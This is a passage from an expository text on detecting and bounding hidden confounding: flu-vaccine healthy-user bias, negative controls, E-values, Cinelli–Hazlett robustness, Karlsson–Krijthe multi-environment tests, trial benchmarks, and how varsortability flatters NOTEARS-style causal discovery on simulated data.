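Jackson, Jackson and colleagues (2005), in *Evidence of bias in estimates of influenza vaccine effectiveness in seniors*, looked for signs of the confounder in deaths that the vaccine could not have prevented. They followed 72,527 people aged 65 and over during an eight-year period and compared vaccinated with unvaccinated people before, during and after the influenza seasons. The table gives relative risks (the risk among vaccinated people divided by that among unvaccinated people) with 95% confidence intervals.

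| Period | Death from any cause | Hospitalization for pneumonia or influenza |
|---|---|---|
| Before the season | 0.39 (0.33–0.47) | 0.72 (0.59–0.89) |
| During the season | 0.56 (0.52–0.61) | 0.82 (0.75–0.89) |
| After the season | 0.74 (0.67–0.80) | 0.95 (0.85–1.07) |

Before the season, when there was little or no influenza to prevent, vaccinated people were 61% less likely to die than unvaccinated people. The difference was largest then and shrank steadily afterwards, whereas a real benefit should be largest while the virus is circulating. A difference in health between the groups would produce this pattern, because people in the last weeks of life seldom go out for a vaccine in the autumn. Many of them die soon afterwards, leaving an unvaccinated group that is more like the vaccinated one. Jackson and colleagues concluded that the bias before the season was large enough to account for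 the whole association during it.

The systematic review *Frequency and impact of confounding by indication and healthy vaccinee bias* recounts an objection to this from Hak and colleagues, who suggested that some influenza circulates in the months around the season, so the vaccine might prevent deaths then too. That could explain a small benefit before the season, but hardly one larger than the benefit during it. The review also describes a study by Wong and colleagues, who reanalyzed a cohort using an instrumental variable, a factor that influences who gets vaccinated but is otherwise unrelated to their risk of death. The off-season benefit disappeared, as expected if it came from differences in health.

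### Why adjustment made things worse

Jackson and colleagues also tried to adjust for health, mainly using diagnosis codes from medical visits. This moved the estimates further from 1 in all three periods. *Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in the Elderly Based on Administrative Databases* covered about 140,000 older people in Manitoba over six seasons. There too, adjusting for key covariates consistently increased the apparent benefit, which was again higher before the season.

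*Evidence of Bias in Studies of Influenza Vaccine Effectiveness in Elderly Patients* (Baxter, Lee and Fireman, 2010) found that vaccination coverage followed a curve as illness and the risk of death increased. This could happen because people with a chronic illness see doctors often and so get vaccinated, while people close to death do not. Patient Care (2007), a magazine for doctors, mentions two studies in which most influenza-related deaths occurred in small groups of older people with low vaccine coverage who had been in hospital that autumn.

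An invented example shows how a curve can make adjustment backfire. The vaccine has no effect, and 10,000 people fall into three groups:

| | People | Share vaccinated | Risk of death | Deaths, vaccinated | Deaths, unvaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 5,000 | 50% | 1% | 25 of 2,500 | 25 of 2,500 |
| Ill but mobile | 4,000 | 80% | 4% | 128 of 3,200 | 32 of 800 |
| Ill and frail | 1,000 | 20% | 30% | 60 of 200 | 240 of 800 |
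| All | 10,000 | 59% | 5.1% | 213 of 5,900 | 297 of 4,100 |

The raw relative risk is 3.6% / 7.2% = 0.50. Now suppose the diagnosis codes show who is ill but not who is frail. Among the ill, 5.5% of vaccinated and 17% of unvaccinated people die. Healthy and ill people each make up half the population, so weighting them equally gives risks of 3.3% for the vaccinated and 9.0% for the unvaccinated. The adjusted relative risk is therefore 0.36, which is further from the true value of 1 than the raw one.

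In the raw comparison, people who are ill but mobile make the vaccinated group look less healthy, which partly offsets the opposite bias from frail people. Adjusting for illness blocks one back-door path but leaves the one through frailty open, so the bias from frailty is no longer offset. The back-door criterion guarantees the right answer when every such path is blocked, but it does not guarantee that blocking some is better than blocking none.

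### The graph behind the method

Deaths before the season are a negative control outcome. The graph has a hidden cause, health, with three arrows:

health → vaccination

health → death before the season

health → death during the season

A fourth arrow, from vaccination to death during the season, is the effect being studied. There is no arrow from vaccination to death before the season, so these two variables can only be associated through health. If adjusting for the recorded variables blocked that path, the association would disappear. If the association persists, the path is still open, and the back-door path from vaccination through health to death during the season is probably open too.

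We can infer the hidden cause only because we know from outside the data that one arrow is missing. All three recorded variables depend on one another, so a DAG with an arrow between every pair fits the data, and FCI would return three lines with circles at both ends.

Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, made the method popular in epidemiology, borrowing the idea from laboratory scientists, who often run an experiment without its active ingredient to see whether the result still appears. A control outcome has to meet two conditions:

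- The treatment does not affect it.
- It shares the hidden causes that could bias the main comparison.

A negative control can also be an exposure, one that cannot affect the outcome but shares hidden causes with the treatment. For the vaccine, this might be a routine eye test in the same autumn, since it would do little to prevent death but frail people might also miss it.

Researchers have to justify both conditions from knowledge of the subject. Death before the influenza season is a good control because it is the same outcome in the same people, only earlier. Death in a car accident would be a poor control because, although the vaccine does not affect it, it may depend much less on frailty. The comparison could then look unbiased even when the main estimate is biased.

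### What a null result shows

If vaccinated and unvaccinated people had died at the same rate before the season, that would have been some evidence against confounding by health, but not proof. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, list three ways a biased study can produce a null result. The sample may be too small, the control may share only some of the hidden causes, or two biases may cancel. In the invented example, if 7.5% of the frail died instead of 30%, the raw relative risk would be almost exactly 1. Adjusting for illness would then lower it to about 0.77 and reveal the bias.

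Defenders of the cohort studies also ran checks. *Effectiveness of influenza vaccine in the community-dwelling elderly*, which pooled 713,872 person-seasons from three American health plans, included analyses of possible bias and residual confounding. Patient Care describes a check from the same debate, in which researchers compared hospitalizations from June to September. The odds ratio (close to a relative risk when the outcome is rare) was 1.0 in 1999 (confidence interval 0.78 to 1.28) and 0.94 in 2000 (0.74 to 1.19).

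This is weak evidence that the winter comparison was unbiased. The intervals allow for a bias of 20% or more. Also, many of the people who were too frail for a vaccine in autumn would have died by summer. In Jackson and colleagues' data, the relative risk of hospitalization was 0.72 before the season and 0.95 after it, with an interval that includes 1. Someone who used only the later period as a control would have missed the bias in hospitalizations.

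An association with the control can also mislead. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023), in *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats*, point out that it may come from measurement error, missing data or conditioning on a collider, and that even when the control is confounded, the main comparison need not be. The case for bias in the vaccine studies therefore depends more on which control was used and how the association changed over time than on whether an association appeared.

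Researchers often don't explain why a negative control should share the bias of the main comparison. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers that used negative controls. Researchers gave this explanation in only 4.3% of them, about eight papers, and in 43.5% they did not specify the type of bias they were looking for. Bots and colleagues recommend writing down the suspected bias, its expected direction and what will count as a null result before running the analysis.

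### From detecting the bias to removing it

Dividing the relative risk during the season by the relative risk in a control period assumes that the bias was the same in both periods, but the change from 0.39 before the season to 0.74 after it shows that the bias was not constant. Dividing by the relative risk before the season gives 0.56 / 0.39 = 1.44, which would mean that the vaccine increases deaths by 44%. Dividing by the relative risk after the season gives 0.56 / 0.74 = 0.76, a 24% reduction, which is still too large if influenza causes only 5% of winter deaths. *On negative outcome control of unobserved confounding as a generalization of difference-in-differences* (Sofer, Richardson and colleagues, 2016) gives the corresponding assumption for difference-in-differences, a common method that subtracts an earlier difference between groups from a later one. The association between the hidden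 confounder and the outcome must be constant over time and equal in the two groups.

*Effectiveness of Inactivated Influenza Vaccines in Preventing Influenza-Associated Deaths and Hospitalizations* covered 1.4 million people in Ontario. It compared weeks with more and less influenza, so that health differences between vaccinated and unvaccinated people would cancel if they were the same in both, and it adjusted for temperature and time trends. The vaccine prevented an estimated 22% of influenza-associated deaths, with a confidence interval from −6% to 42%. If influenza causes 5% of winter deaths, this is about 1% of all winter deaths. A Dutch randomized trial, described in CIDRAP's *Fresh doubts, new support for flu shots for seniors*, found 50% fewer confirmed influenza cases among vaccinated people overall, but only 23% fewer among those over 70. The negative control therefore discredits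 the claim that vaccination halves mortality, but does not show that the vaccine is useless.

Researchers can also compare two vaccines instead of comparing vaccinated with unvaccinated people. *Assessing residual bias in estimating influenza vaccine effectiveness* did this with 350,921 patients. Before the season, the relative risk of death compared with unvaccinated patients was 0.72 for the standard dose and 0.60 for a high dose. For the high dose compared with the standard dose, it was 0.89, with an interval from 0.77 to 1.03. Recipients of the two vaccines are probably more alike in health than vaccinated and unvaccinated people are, but comparing them doesn't estimate the benefit of vaccination over no vaccination.

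Researchers can sometimes calculate the effect itself if they have two negative controls, an outcome and an exposure. Bots and colleagues call this the confounding bridge. It is part of proximal causal inference, which treats negative controls as proxies (imperfect measurements) of the hidden cause. Researchers also use proxies for a separate purpose, to improve prediction. The earlier linear example can show how the bridge works. In that example, X and Y have a correlation of 0.8, of which 0.3 is the effect of X and 0.5 comes from U. We now add a control outcome N = 0.7U + noise and a control exposure Z = 0.6U + noise. N and Z each have variance 1 and no other links to the rest of the graph.

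The effect of U on Y is some multiple h of its effect on N. In Y − bX − hN the contributions of U therefore cancel, and what remains is noise that is uncorrelated with X and Z. That gives two equations for the two unknowns, b and h:

cov(X, Y) = b + h cov(X, N), or 0.8 = b + 0.63h

cov(Z, Y) = b cov(Z, X) + h cov(Z, N), or 0.495 = 0.54b + 0.42h

The solution is b = 0.3, the true effect. But this result depends heavily on the arrows missing from the graph. If Z directly raised Y by only 0.05 per unit, the same calculation would give about 0.05 instead of 0.3. The error is so large partly because X and U have a correlation of 0.9, which leaves little variation in U that the proxies can capture separately from X. Bots and colleagues cite a simulation study in which corrections based on negative control exposures were unreliable when researchers measured either exposure with error.

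Schuemie and colleagues proposed a third approach, calibration, which uses dozens of negative controls to estimate the typical size of a study design's errors. Suppose the controls have an average relative risk of 0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.15 on the log scale. A relative risk of 0.7 with a standard error of 0.05 on the same scale is 7 standard errors from no effect by the usual calculation, but calibration reduces this to less than 1. Calibration helps only if the controls are subject to the same kinds of bias as the main comparison, and Bots and colleagues warn that it also makes real effects harder to detect.

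### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Sensitivity analysis does not require a negative control. It asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result, and leaves the reader to judge whether such a confounder is plausible. VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, describe the confounder by two ratios. RR_UD is the largest ratio between the risks of the outcome at different levels of the confounder, within either treatment group. RR_EU is the largest ratio by which any level of the confounder is more common in one treatment group than in the other. Together they can change a relative risk by at most the factor

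B = RR_UD × RR_EU / (RR_UD + RR_EU − 1)

The E-value is the strength both ratios would need if they were equal. Setting both to E, and B to the observed relative risk RR, gives E² = RR(2E − 1), so

E = RR + √(RR(RR − 1))

To calculate the E-value for a relative risk below 1, we first invert the relative risk. For deaths during the season, 1 / 0.56 = 1.79, and the E-value is 1.79 + √(1.79 × 0.79) = 2.97. For the confidence limit closer to 1 (0.61), the E-value is 2.66.

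A confounder with both ratios below 2.97 could not explain the whole association during the season. VanderWeele and Ding remark that two- or threefold effects are not particularly common in biomedical and social research, and that a variable with effects that large on both treatment and outcome is probably rarer still. However, the relative risk of 0.39 before the season has an E-value of 4.57, and even the upper limit of its interval, 0.47, has one of 3.68. If confounding produced that association, the vaccine data contained stronger confounding than was needed to explain the apparent benefit during the season, and VanderWeele and Ding's guidance would make that benefit look more secure than it is.

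The E-value can also exaggerate the threat from confounding, because B is a worst case. If frailty multiplies the risk of death by 10 and is twice as common among the unvaccinated, B is 1.82, enough to explain a relative risk of 0.56. But if 10% of unvaccinated and 5% of vaccinated people are frail, frailty lowers the relative risk only to 0.76. The bias would reach 1.82 only if all of the unvaccinated and half of the vaccinated were frail. VanderWeele and Ding acknowledge that a rare confounder causes less bias than the formula allows.

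Critics object that the E-value is only the relative risk on another scale. Two studies with the same relative risk therefore have the same E-value, even if one recorded far more about its subjects' health. MacLehose, Ahern and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of Making Assumptions in Bias Analysis*, note that the method requires users to specify only some of the quantities that determine the bias. VanderWeele and Ding count this as an advantage, because fewer assumptions leave less room for choosing convenient ones, but it also allows researchers to report an E-value without naming any confounder. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) found that few papers with E-values concluded that confounding threatened their results, and that the E-values in those papers overlapped with the E-values in the rest. VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of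 E-values*, accepted that some researchers had misused the measure and proposed guidelines in response.

### Comparing the hidden cause with a recorded one

A number such as 2.97 is easier to judge when compared with the strength of a known confounder. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, formalized this comparison for linear regression. They measure a confounder's strength by partial R², the share it would explain of the variation that the recorded variables leave unexplained. Their robustness value is the partial R² the confounder would need with both treatment and outcome to reduce the estimated effect to zero.

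For the correlation of 0.8, solving r² / (1 − r) = 0.64 / 0.36 gives a robustness value r of about 0.71. If the confounder explained all the remaining variation in the outcome, it would need to explain only 64% of the variation in the treatment, the same limit as in the earlier linear example.

Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a study of whether people injured in attacks on their villages in Darfur became more or less favorable to peace. The attackers bombed villages crudely and knew almost nothing about individuals, but they targeted women for sexual violence. A researcher could therefore argue that, within a village, no hidden confounder was as strongly associated with injury as gender was. With Cinelli and Hazlett's method, the researcher can turn this argument into an upper limit on the bias and compare that limit with the estimated effect.

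Researchers had often made the comparison informally, by looking at the coefficient of a recorded variable in the regression. This can mislead even if the recorded variable and the hidden confounder are independent. Both affect the treatment, which makes the treatment a collider, so including it in the regression makes them dependent. The hidden confounder then distorts the benchmark coefficient. The formal method corrects for this, but not for a poor choice of benchmark. In the vaccine study, frailty was missing from the records, and the regression could not have shown how much it mattered. Researchers would naturally have chosen the recorded diagnoses as the benchmark, and could have made a reasonable-sounding argument that nothing hidden was more important.

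## Detecting a hidden confounder by comparing environments

*Combining observational datasets from multiple environments to detect hidden confounding* (Karlsson and Krijthe, 2022) proposes a test that doesn't require a negative control, which is an outcome the researcher knows the treatment cannot affect. The test needs data from many environments, i.e. sources with their own distributions, such as hospitals, states or years. It also needs an assumption about how the environments differ. For hospitals, the assumption is that how a hospital assigns treatment carries no information about how ill its patients are or how they respond.

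### Two patients from the same hospital

The test treats each hospital's mechanisms as random draws. θ_T describes how the hospital assigns treatment, θ_Y how outcomes arise there, and θ_U how a possible hidden cause U is distributed among its patients. The test assumes that θ_T, θ_Y and θ_U are drawn independently of one another, an assumption known as independent causal mechanisms. All hospitals share one acyclic graph, and treatment comes before outcome.

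Take two patients, i and j, from the same hospital. If we know i's treatment T_i, does j's treatment T_j help to predict i's outcome Y_i? Without a hidden confounder, two paths connect T_j and Y_i:

- T_j ← θ_T → T_i → Y_i
- T_j → Y_j ← θ_Y → Y_i

Conditioning on T_i blocks the first path, and the collider at Y_j blocks the second, so T_j and Y_i are independent given T_i. If age affects both treatment and outcome and is recorded in the data, we also have to condition on both patients' ages.

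A hidden cause of both treatment and outcome adds two open paths:

- T_j ← θ_T → T_i ← U_i → Y_i
- T_j ← U_j ← θ_U → U_i → Y_i

T_i is a collider on the first path, so conditioning on it opens the path. The second path contains no recorded variable that could block it. Both paths disappear if U affects only the treatment or only the outcome. Karlsson and Krijthe used a computer to check all 40 acyclic graphs that can connect a treatment, a later outcome, a recorded common cause and a hidden variable. T_j and Y_i were dependent only in the graphs where the hidden variable was a confounder.

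Unlike FCI, the test can detect the hidden cause even if the treatment also affects the outcome. T_j takes the place of Z₁ in the earlier example, and the assumption of independent mechanisms supplies the outside knowledge that FCI lacked.

### How the dependence can cancel

The strength of the dependence is determined by what varies between hospitals. In a linear example adapted from Karlsson and Krijthe, U is the severity of a patient's illness, T is the dose and Y is a later symptom score:

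U = θ_U + noise

T = U + θ_T + noise

Y = U + θ_Y + noise

The noise terms and θ_Y all have variance 1. The dose has no effect, but within any hospital the symptom score rises by 0.5 for each additional unit of dose, because sicker patients receive more.

| What varies between hospitals, apart from θ_Y | Partial correlation of T_j and Y_i given T_i |
|---|---|
| Dosing policy (θ_T has variance 1) | −0.125 |
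| Severity of illness (θ_U has variance 1) | 0.125 |
| Both | 0 |

In the first row, a high dose for j suggests that the hospital prescribes generously. Patient i's dose is then weaker evidence of severe illness, so we expect a lower symptom score. In the second row, a high dose for j suggests that the hospital sees very ill patients, so we expect a higher score. In the third row, these two effects cancel, so the test would miss the confounder no matter how many hospitals took part.

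The cancellation happens when the ratio of between-hospital to within-hospital variation is the same for severity and dosing policy. Faithfulness excludes exact equality, but near-equality can still cause problems, as in the smoking model of Robins and colleagues. When Karlsson and Krijthe simulated 1,000 environments, the probability of detection fell towards zero as the two ratios approached each other. A researcher could not tell from the data that this was happening, because U is not recorded.

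Stronger confounding can also be harder to detect. If severity has ten times as much influence on both dose and symptoms, the bias in the first row grows from 0.5 to 0.99, but the partial correlation shrinks to about −0.05. This happens because the dose is then almost a direct measurement of severity, so j's dose adds little information beyond i's dose. Detection also became less likely in Karlsson and Krijthe's simulations once the confounder's influence on treatment and outcome passed a certain point.

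### Running the test

For yes-or-no treatments and outcomes, the procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the patients in each hospital into pairs that do not overlap.
2. Take one pair from each hospital and count how often each value of T_j occurs with each value of Y_i. Make one table for the pairs in which i received the treatment and another for the rest.
3. Use a G-test, which compares the counts with those expected under independence. Add up the results for both tables and for all the sets of pairs.
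4. Compare the total with a chi-squared distribution. If there are few hospitals, shuffle the data many times instead to find out what totals chance would produce.

Each hospital contributes only one pair to a table, so the number of hospitals matters more than the number of patients. With one pair per hospital, a test would need about 500 hospitals to detect a partial correlation of 0.125 four times out of five.

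Karlsson and Krijthe tested the procedure on simulated binary data with different strengths of confounding. A strength of 1 means that raising U by one unit multiplies the odds of both treatment and outcome by about 2.7, while a strength of 5 multiplies them by about 148. With 25 environments, the probability of detection approached one at a strength of 5 as the number of samples per environment grew, but the simulations did not show whether it would at a strength of 1. Detection improved much faster with 100 or 200 environments.

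They also compared their test with a simpler one, which assumes that θ_Y never varies and checks whether the outcome has the same distribution in every environment given the treatment. Across 500 environments with 100 samples each, the simpler test's false alarms increased as soon as θ_Y began to vary, while those of the new test stayed close to zero.

The new test did worse in other conditions. In *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms*, Karlsson and Krijthe (2025) report simulations with 100 environments and 50 samples in each. Their original software for nonlinear data raised a false alarm in 28% of simulations, instead of the intended 5%, and detected a real confounder in 80%. It combined 25 p-values by adding their logarithms, so small errors in each could accumulate. A revised version, which uses the smallest p-value and calibrates each test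 by shuffling, raised fewer false alarms and detected the confounder in 88% of simulations.

### Mechanisms that change together, or not at all

Suppose well-funded hospitals treat patients more readily and also provide better nursing. Funding does not bias a comparison between patients in the same hospital, because it is the same for all of them. But θ_T and θ_Y now vary together, which connects T_j to Y_i through the two mechanisms, and conditioning on T_i does not block this connection. If we remove U from the linear example and give θ_T and θ_Y a correlation of 0.5, the partial correlation is 0.15, compared with 0.125 for the real confounder. The test would therefore be more likely to raise a false alarm here than to detect that confounder.

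Karlsson and Krijthe found false alarms of this kind for every pair of mechanisms except those of the recorded and the hidden common causes. The independence assumption therefore matters as much as the data. It is doubtful for hospitals, where money, staff and reputation affect many things at once. It may be more plausible if, for example, treatment differs because of regional rules unrelated to the quality of care.

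If neither θ_T nor θ_U varies, the test has no power, because each open path runs through one of them. This could happen if all hospitals followed the same guideline and saw similar patients. Variation in either is enough in principle, and a researcher can look for it by checking whether treatment rates differ between hospitals.

Selection can also cause false alarms. If treatment and outcome influence whether a patient appears in the data, and this influence differs between hospitals, T_j and Y_i are dependent even without a hidden confounder. A selection rule that is the same in every hospital does not cause this dependence.

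### Comparing regression coefficients

The 2025 paper replaces pairs of patients with regressions. Karlsson and Krijthe first fit two regressions in each environment, one predicting treatment from the recorded covariates and one predicting the outcome from treatment and covariates. They then test whether the coefficients of the two regressions vary together across environments, using a statistic that summarizes all the covariances between the two sets of coefficients. To estimate how large the statistic would be by chance, they resample the data, refit the regressions and shuffle the treatment regression's coefficients among the environments. Without the resampling, errors in the estimated coefficients cause too many false alarms.

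The linear example shows why a hidden confounder links the coefficients. When only dosing policy and θ_Y vary, a hospital's average dose is θ_T. Regressing symptoms on dose within that hospital gives a slope of 0.5 and an intercept of θ_Y − θ_T/2. A hospital that prescribes higher doses therefore has a lower intercept, even though its policy doesn't affect symptoms. Across hospitals, the correlation between average dose and intercept is about −0.45. Detecting this correlation four times out of five takes fewer than 40 hospitals if each has enough patients to estimate its regressions precisely, compared with about 500 for single pairs.

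For a linear model with normally distributed noise, the paper states that the coefficients are dependent if and only if there is a hidden confounder, provided that treatment policy or the confounder's distribution varies. The proof assumes that two quantities are dependent if they share a parameter, which isn't always true. When severity and dosing policy both vary with variance 1, the average dose is θ_T + θ_U and the intercept is θ_Y + (θ_U − θ_T)/2. If the draws are normal, these are independent. The new test can therefore miss a hidden confounder, as the old one can, and it too needs an assumption like faithfulness.

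It also needs regressions of the right form. The table shows how often each method raised an alarm in 250 simulated data sets. Each data set had 100 environments of 100 samples each, and the outcome mechanism varied between environments. The kernel versions use a conditional independence test that does not assume linear relationships.

| Method | False alarms, linear data | False alarms, cubic data | Detection, linear data | Detection, cubic data |
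|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficients, linear regressions | 5% | 65% | 100% | 53% |
| Coefficients, cubic regressions | 6% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Pairs, partial correlation | 4% | 58% | 100% | 43% |
| Pairs, kernel | 2% | 11% | 70% | 35% |
| Same outcome distribution everywhere, partial correlation | 81% | 68% | 86% | 71% |
| Same outcome distribution everywhere, kernel | 43% | 38% | 42% | 34% |

With cubic regressions, the new test was almost perfect. With linear regressions on cubic data, it raised an alarm more often when there was no hidden confounder (65%) than when there was one (53%), so an alarm was not evidence of hidden confounding. Using regressions that are more flexible than necessary is safer than using ones that are too simple. In another simulation, with quadratic relationships, polynomials of up to degree 10 kept false alarms below 5% but reduced power, which larger samples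 could partly restore.

Karlsson and Krijthe also tested the methods on records of twin births in the United States from 1989 to 1991, with the state of birth as the environment. They used real covariates, such as the mother's age and the number of prenatal visits, but simulated the treatment and outcome so that they knew the five confounders and could hide some of them. The coefficient test detected hidden confounders more often than the other methods, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5% when all five confounders were recorded.

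Both papers acknowledge that no such test is a complete solution. A hidden confounder, dependent mechanisms or a badly chosen regression can each cause an alarm, and the test cannot distinguish between them. The 2025 paper recommends that, if there is no alarm, researchers should consider both unconfoundedness and independent mechanisms to hold. This goes too far, because there might also be no alarm if there were too few environments, too little variation between them or a cancellation.

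### Using a randomized trial as the benchmark

With a randomized trial of the same treatment, researchers can estimate the strength of hidden confounding as well as detect it. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, measure its strength by Γ, the largest factor by which knowing the hidden variable could change a patient's odds of treatment, given the recorded covariates. Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. For each value of Γ, they calculate the range of average effects compatible with the observational data. They start at 1 and increase Γ until the range is statistically compatible with the trial's result. This final value is a lower bound on the true strength, at a chosen confidence level in large samples.

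An E-value does not measure how strong the confounding actually is. De Bartolomeis and colleagues flag a study if the lower bound on that strength exceeds a critical value, the smallest Γ at which the observational range includes zero. This critical value resembles the E-value.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues applied the method to the Women's Health Initiative, which included a trial and an observational study of hormone replacement therapy. The observational study suggested that the therapy protected women against heart disease and stroke, but the trial indicated the opposite. Later research traced much of the conflict to differences in how long ago the women had started the therapy. They therefore analyzed the data with and without women who had used the therapy before.

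| Outcome | Women included | Critical value | Lower bound | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | All | 1.164 | 1.224 | Yes |
| Heart disease | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.009 | No |
| Stroke | All | 1.172 | 1.207 | Yes |
| Stroke | No previous use | 1.017 | 1.052 | Yes |

A test for any hidden confounding would have flagged all four analyses, since every lower bound is above 1. The new method does not flag the heart disease analysis among women with no previous use, but the margin is only 0.008. For stroke, the remaining flag is consistent with experts' suspicion that other confounders are still missing.

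The method assumes that patients with the same recorded covariates would benefit equally in both studies, on average. If they would not, the difference can look like confounding. Karlsson and Krijthe's tests do not need this assumption. The observational study must also include the kinds of patients who took part in the trial. Hidden confounding among patients unlike those in the trial would not affect the bound, however strong it was. The method also misses biases that cancel out on average, and its bound is loose if the hidden variable is only weakly related to the outcome. A low bound is therefore only weak evidence that confounding is mild.

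### Conditioning on more history

Data from a single system recorded over time allow another kind of comparison. Adedayo (2026), in *Markovianity-Based Conditioning Depth Diagnostics for Hidden Confounding in Observational Datasets*, learns a causal graph repeatedly, conditioning on more past observations each time. If the recorded variables describe the system completely and its memory is limited to, say, three time steps, conditioning on more than three should leave the graph much the same. If a hidden process with its own memory affects several variables, older observations can keep providing information about it, so the graph may keep changing.

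In simulations, graphs for fully recorded systems were comparatively stable, while graphs for systems with hidden memory changed as the history grew. The contrast was clearest for two algorithms based on Granger causality, a test of whether one variable's past improves predictions of another. It was weaker for two versions of PCMCI, an adaptation of the PC algorithm to time series. In four sets of calcium imaging recordings, which track the activity of neurons, Adedayo also found that the number of arrows dropped sharply as the history grew and then leveled off. This suggests that graphs based on a short history contained false arrows, but a fully recorded system with a longer memory could produce the same pattern.

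Adedayo presents the method as a warning signal, not a test for confounding, because a graph can also keep changing when the system changes over time, when there is measurement error or when observations are too far apart. Adedayo proposes a way to calibrate how much change is too much but does not yet apply it. A stable graph does not rule out confounding either. Suppose a hidden shock takes a new, independent value at every time step and affects X one step before it affects Y. Past values of X then help predict Y, so the algorithm draws the same false arrow from X to Y however much history it conditions on.

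## Learned graphs tested on simulated data

Researchers usually test causal discovery algorithms on simulated data, because whoever writes the equations knows the true graph, including any hidden causes, and can count an algorithm's mistakes. A family of algorithms that began in 2018 did very well on such tests, partly because the simulations contained an unintended clue to the causal order.

### Acyclicity as a constraint

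The first of them, NOTEARS, which Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018) presented in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, looks for a matrix W in which Wᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from variable i to variable j, and zero means no arrow. Given a data table X with n observations of d variables, it minimizes

‖X − XW‖² / 2n + λ Σ|Wᵢⱼ|

subject to tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0

The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its supposed causes. The second is a sparsity penalty, which removes arrows that hardly improve the predictions. The constraint rules out cycles. W∘W contains the squared weights, so positive and negative weights cannot cancel. Each diagonal entry of its kth power is the total weight of the routes that start at one variable, follow k arrows and return to it. The matrix exponential, exp, adds up these powers, each divided by k!, and the trace, tr, adds up the diagonal. A DAG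 has no such routes, so only the zeroth power adds to the trace, contributing 1 for each of the d variables. The trace is therefore d, and the expression is zero.

If X → Y and Y → X both have weight 1, the trace is 2(1 + 1/2! + 1/4! + …) ≈ 3.09, and subtracting 2 leaves 1.09. With weights of 0.5, the result is 0.06. Removing either arrow makes the result zero.

The NOTEARS constraint penalizes only cycles, so it is zero even for a DAG with missing or reversed arrows, or with a false arrow between two variables that only share a hidden cause. When a hidden cause gives X and Y a correlation of 0.8, X → Y and Y → X both satisfy the constraint, and no other graph available to NOTEARS fits the data. NOTEARS selects between the two by squared error.

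### Counting the mistakes

Four scores are common when the true graph is available:

- Structural Hamming distance (SHD) is the number of arrows one has to add, delete or reverse to turn the learned graph into the true one.
- Precision is the share of learned arrows that are in the true graph.
- Recall is the share of true arrows that the algorithm found. Researchers often combine precision P and recall R into F₁ = 2PR / (P + R).
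- Structural intervention distance (SID) is the number of ordered pairs of variables for which the learned graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention, when we adjust for the direct causes it assigns to the variable we set.

Suppose the true graph is A → B → C. Each of these learned graphs contains one mistake:

| Learned graph | SHD | Precision | Recall | F₁ | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
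| A → B → C and A → C | 1 | 67% | 100% | 0.80 | 0 |
| B → C only | 1 | 100% | 50% | 0.67 | 1 |
| A ← B → C | 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 3 |

The extra arrow does not harm effect estimates, because it only leads us to adjust for an earlier variable that we could have ignored. The reversed arrow is much worse. The third graph implies that setting A changes neither B nor C, when it actually changes both, and that setting B changes A, when it does not. SHD counts the two mistakes equally. The third graph is also Markov equivalent to the true one, so no independence test could have revealed the mistake. For this reason, some researchers also compare equivalence classes.

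### Sorting by variance

Let A have variance 1, and let B = 1.5A + noise, where the noise also has variance 1, so B has variance 3.25. Leaving aside the sparsity penalty, the graph A → B has a squared error of 2: 1 for A, which has no causes to predict it from, and 1 for the noise in B. The graph B → A has an error of 3.56: 3.25 for B, which now has no causes, and 0.31 for the part of A that B doesn't predict. NOTEARS therefore selects the correct arrow.

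Now suppose someone records A in decimeters instead of meters, which multiplies its values by 10. The errors become 101 for A → B and 34 for B → A, so NOTEARS selects the wrong arrow, although only the unit has changed. If we standardize the variables by rescaling each to variance 1, both graphs have an error of 1.31, so the error can't be used to choose between them.

In *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021) showed that common simulations nearly always resemble the first case. Each variable inherits variance from its causes and adds its own noise, so variance tends to grow along the causal order. If we add C = 1.5B + noise to the example, the variances are 1, 3.25 and 8.31, and sorting by variance recovers the order A, B, C.

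To measure how well the order of variances matches the causal order, Reisach and colleagues defined varsortability, the share of directed paths whose first variable has a lower variance than their last. A value of 1 means that sorting by variance gives a correct causal order, and chance would give 0.5. Researchers often drew the weights of their simulated arrows at random, with sizes between 0.5 and 2. Two thirds of such weights are larger than 1 in size, which is enough to give the effect a higher variance than the cause if the two have no common causes and no other path connects them. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in these linear simulations and more than 0.71 in common nonlinear ones.

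Reisach and colleagues then built a baseline algorithm that sorts the variables by variance alone, regresses each one on those before it, and drops weak predictors. They compared it with NOTEARS and with GOLEM, a related method that maximizes a likelihood, on graphs of up to 50 variables with 1,000 observations. On the raw data, the sorting baseline matched both methods in SHD and SID.

After standardizing, the baseline could do no better than a random order. NOTEARS also did far worse than on the raw data, and neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class. The version of GOLEM that allows noise variances to differ did improve. On raw data, its first optimization steps favor arrows into variables with low variance, which is usually the wrong direction. Reisach and colleagues conjecture that these first steps largely determine the outcome.

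Variance could still be a useful clue in a field where we had reason to believe that it grows along the causal order. But most real variables have no natural common unit, and even when they do, an effect can vary less than its cause. For example, a dart player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target, but the player's distance may vary more than the dart's. In a real data set on protein signaling, varsortability was only 0.57.

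### What standardizing leaves behind

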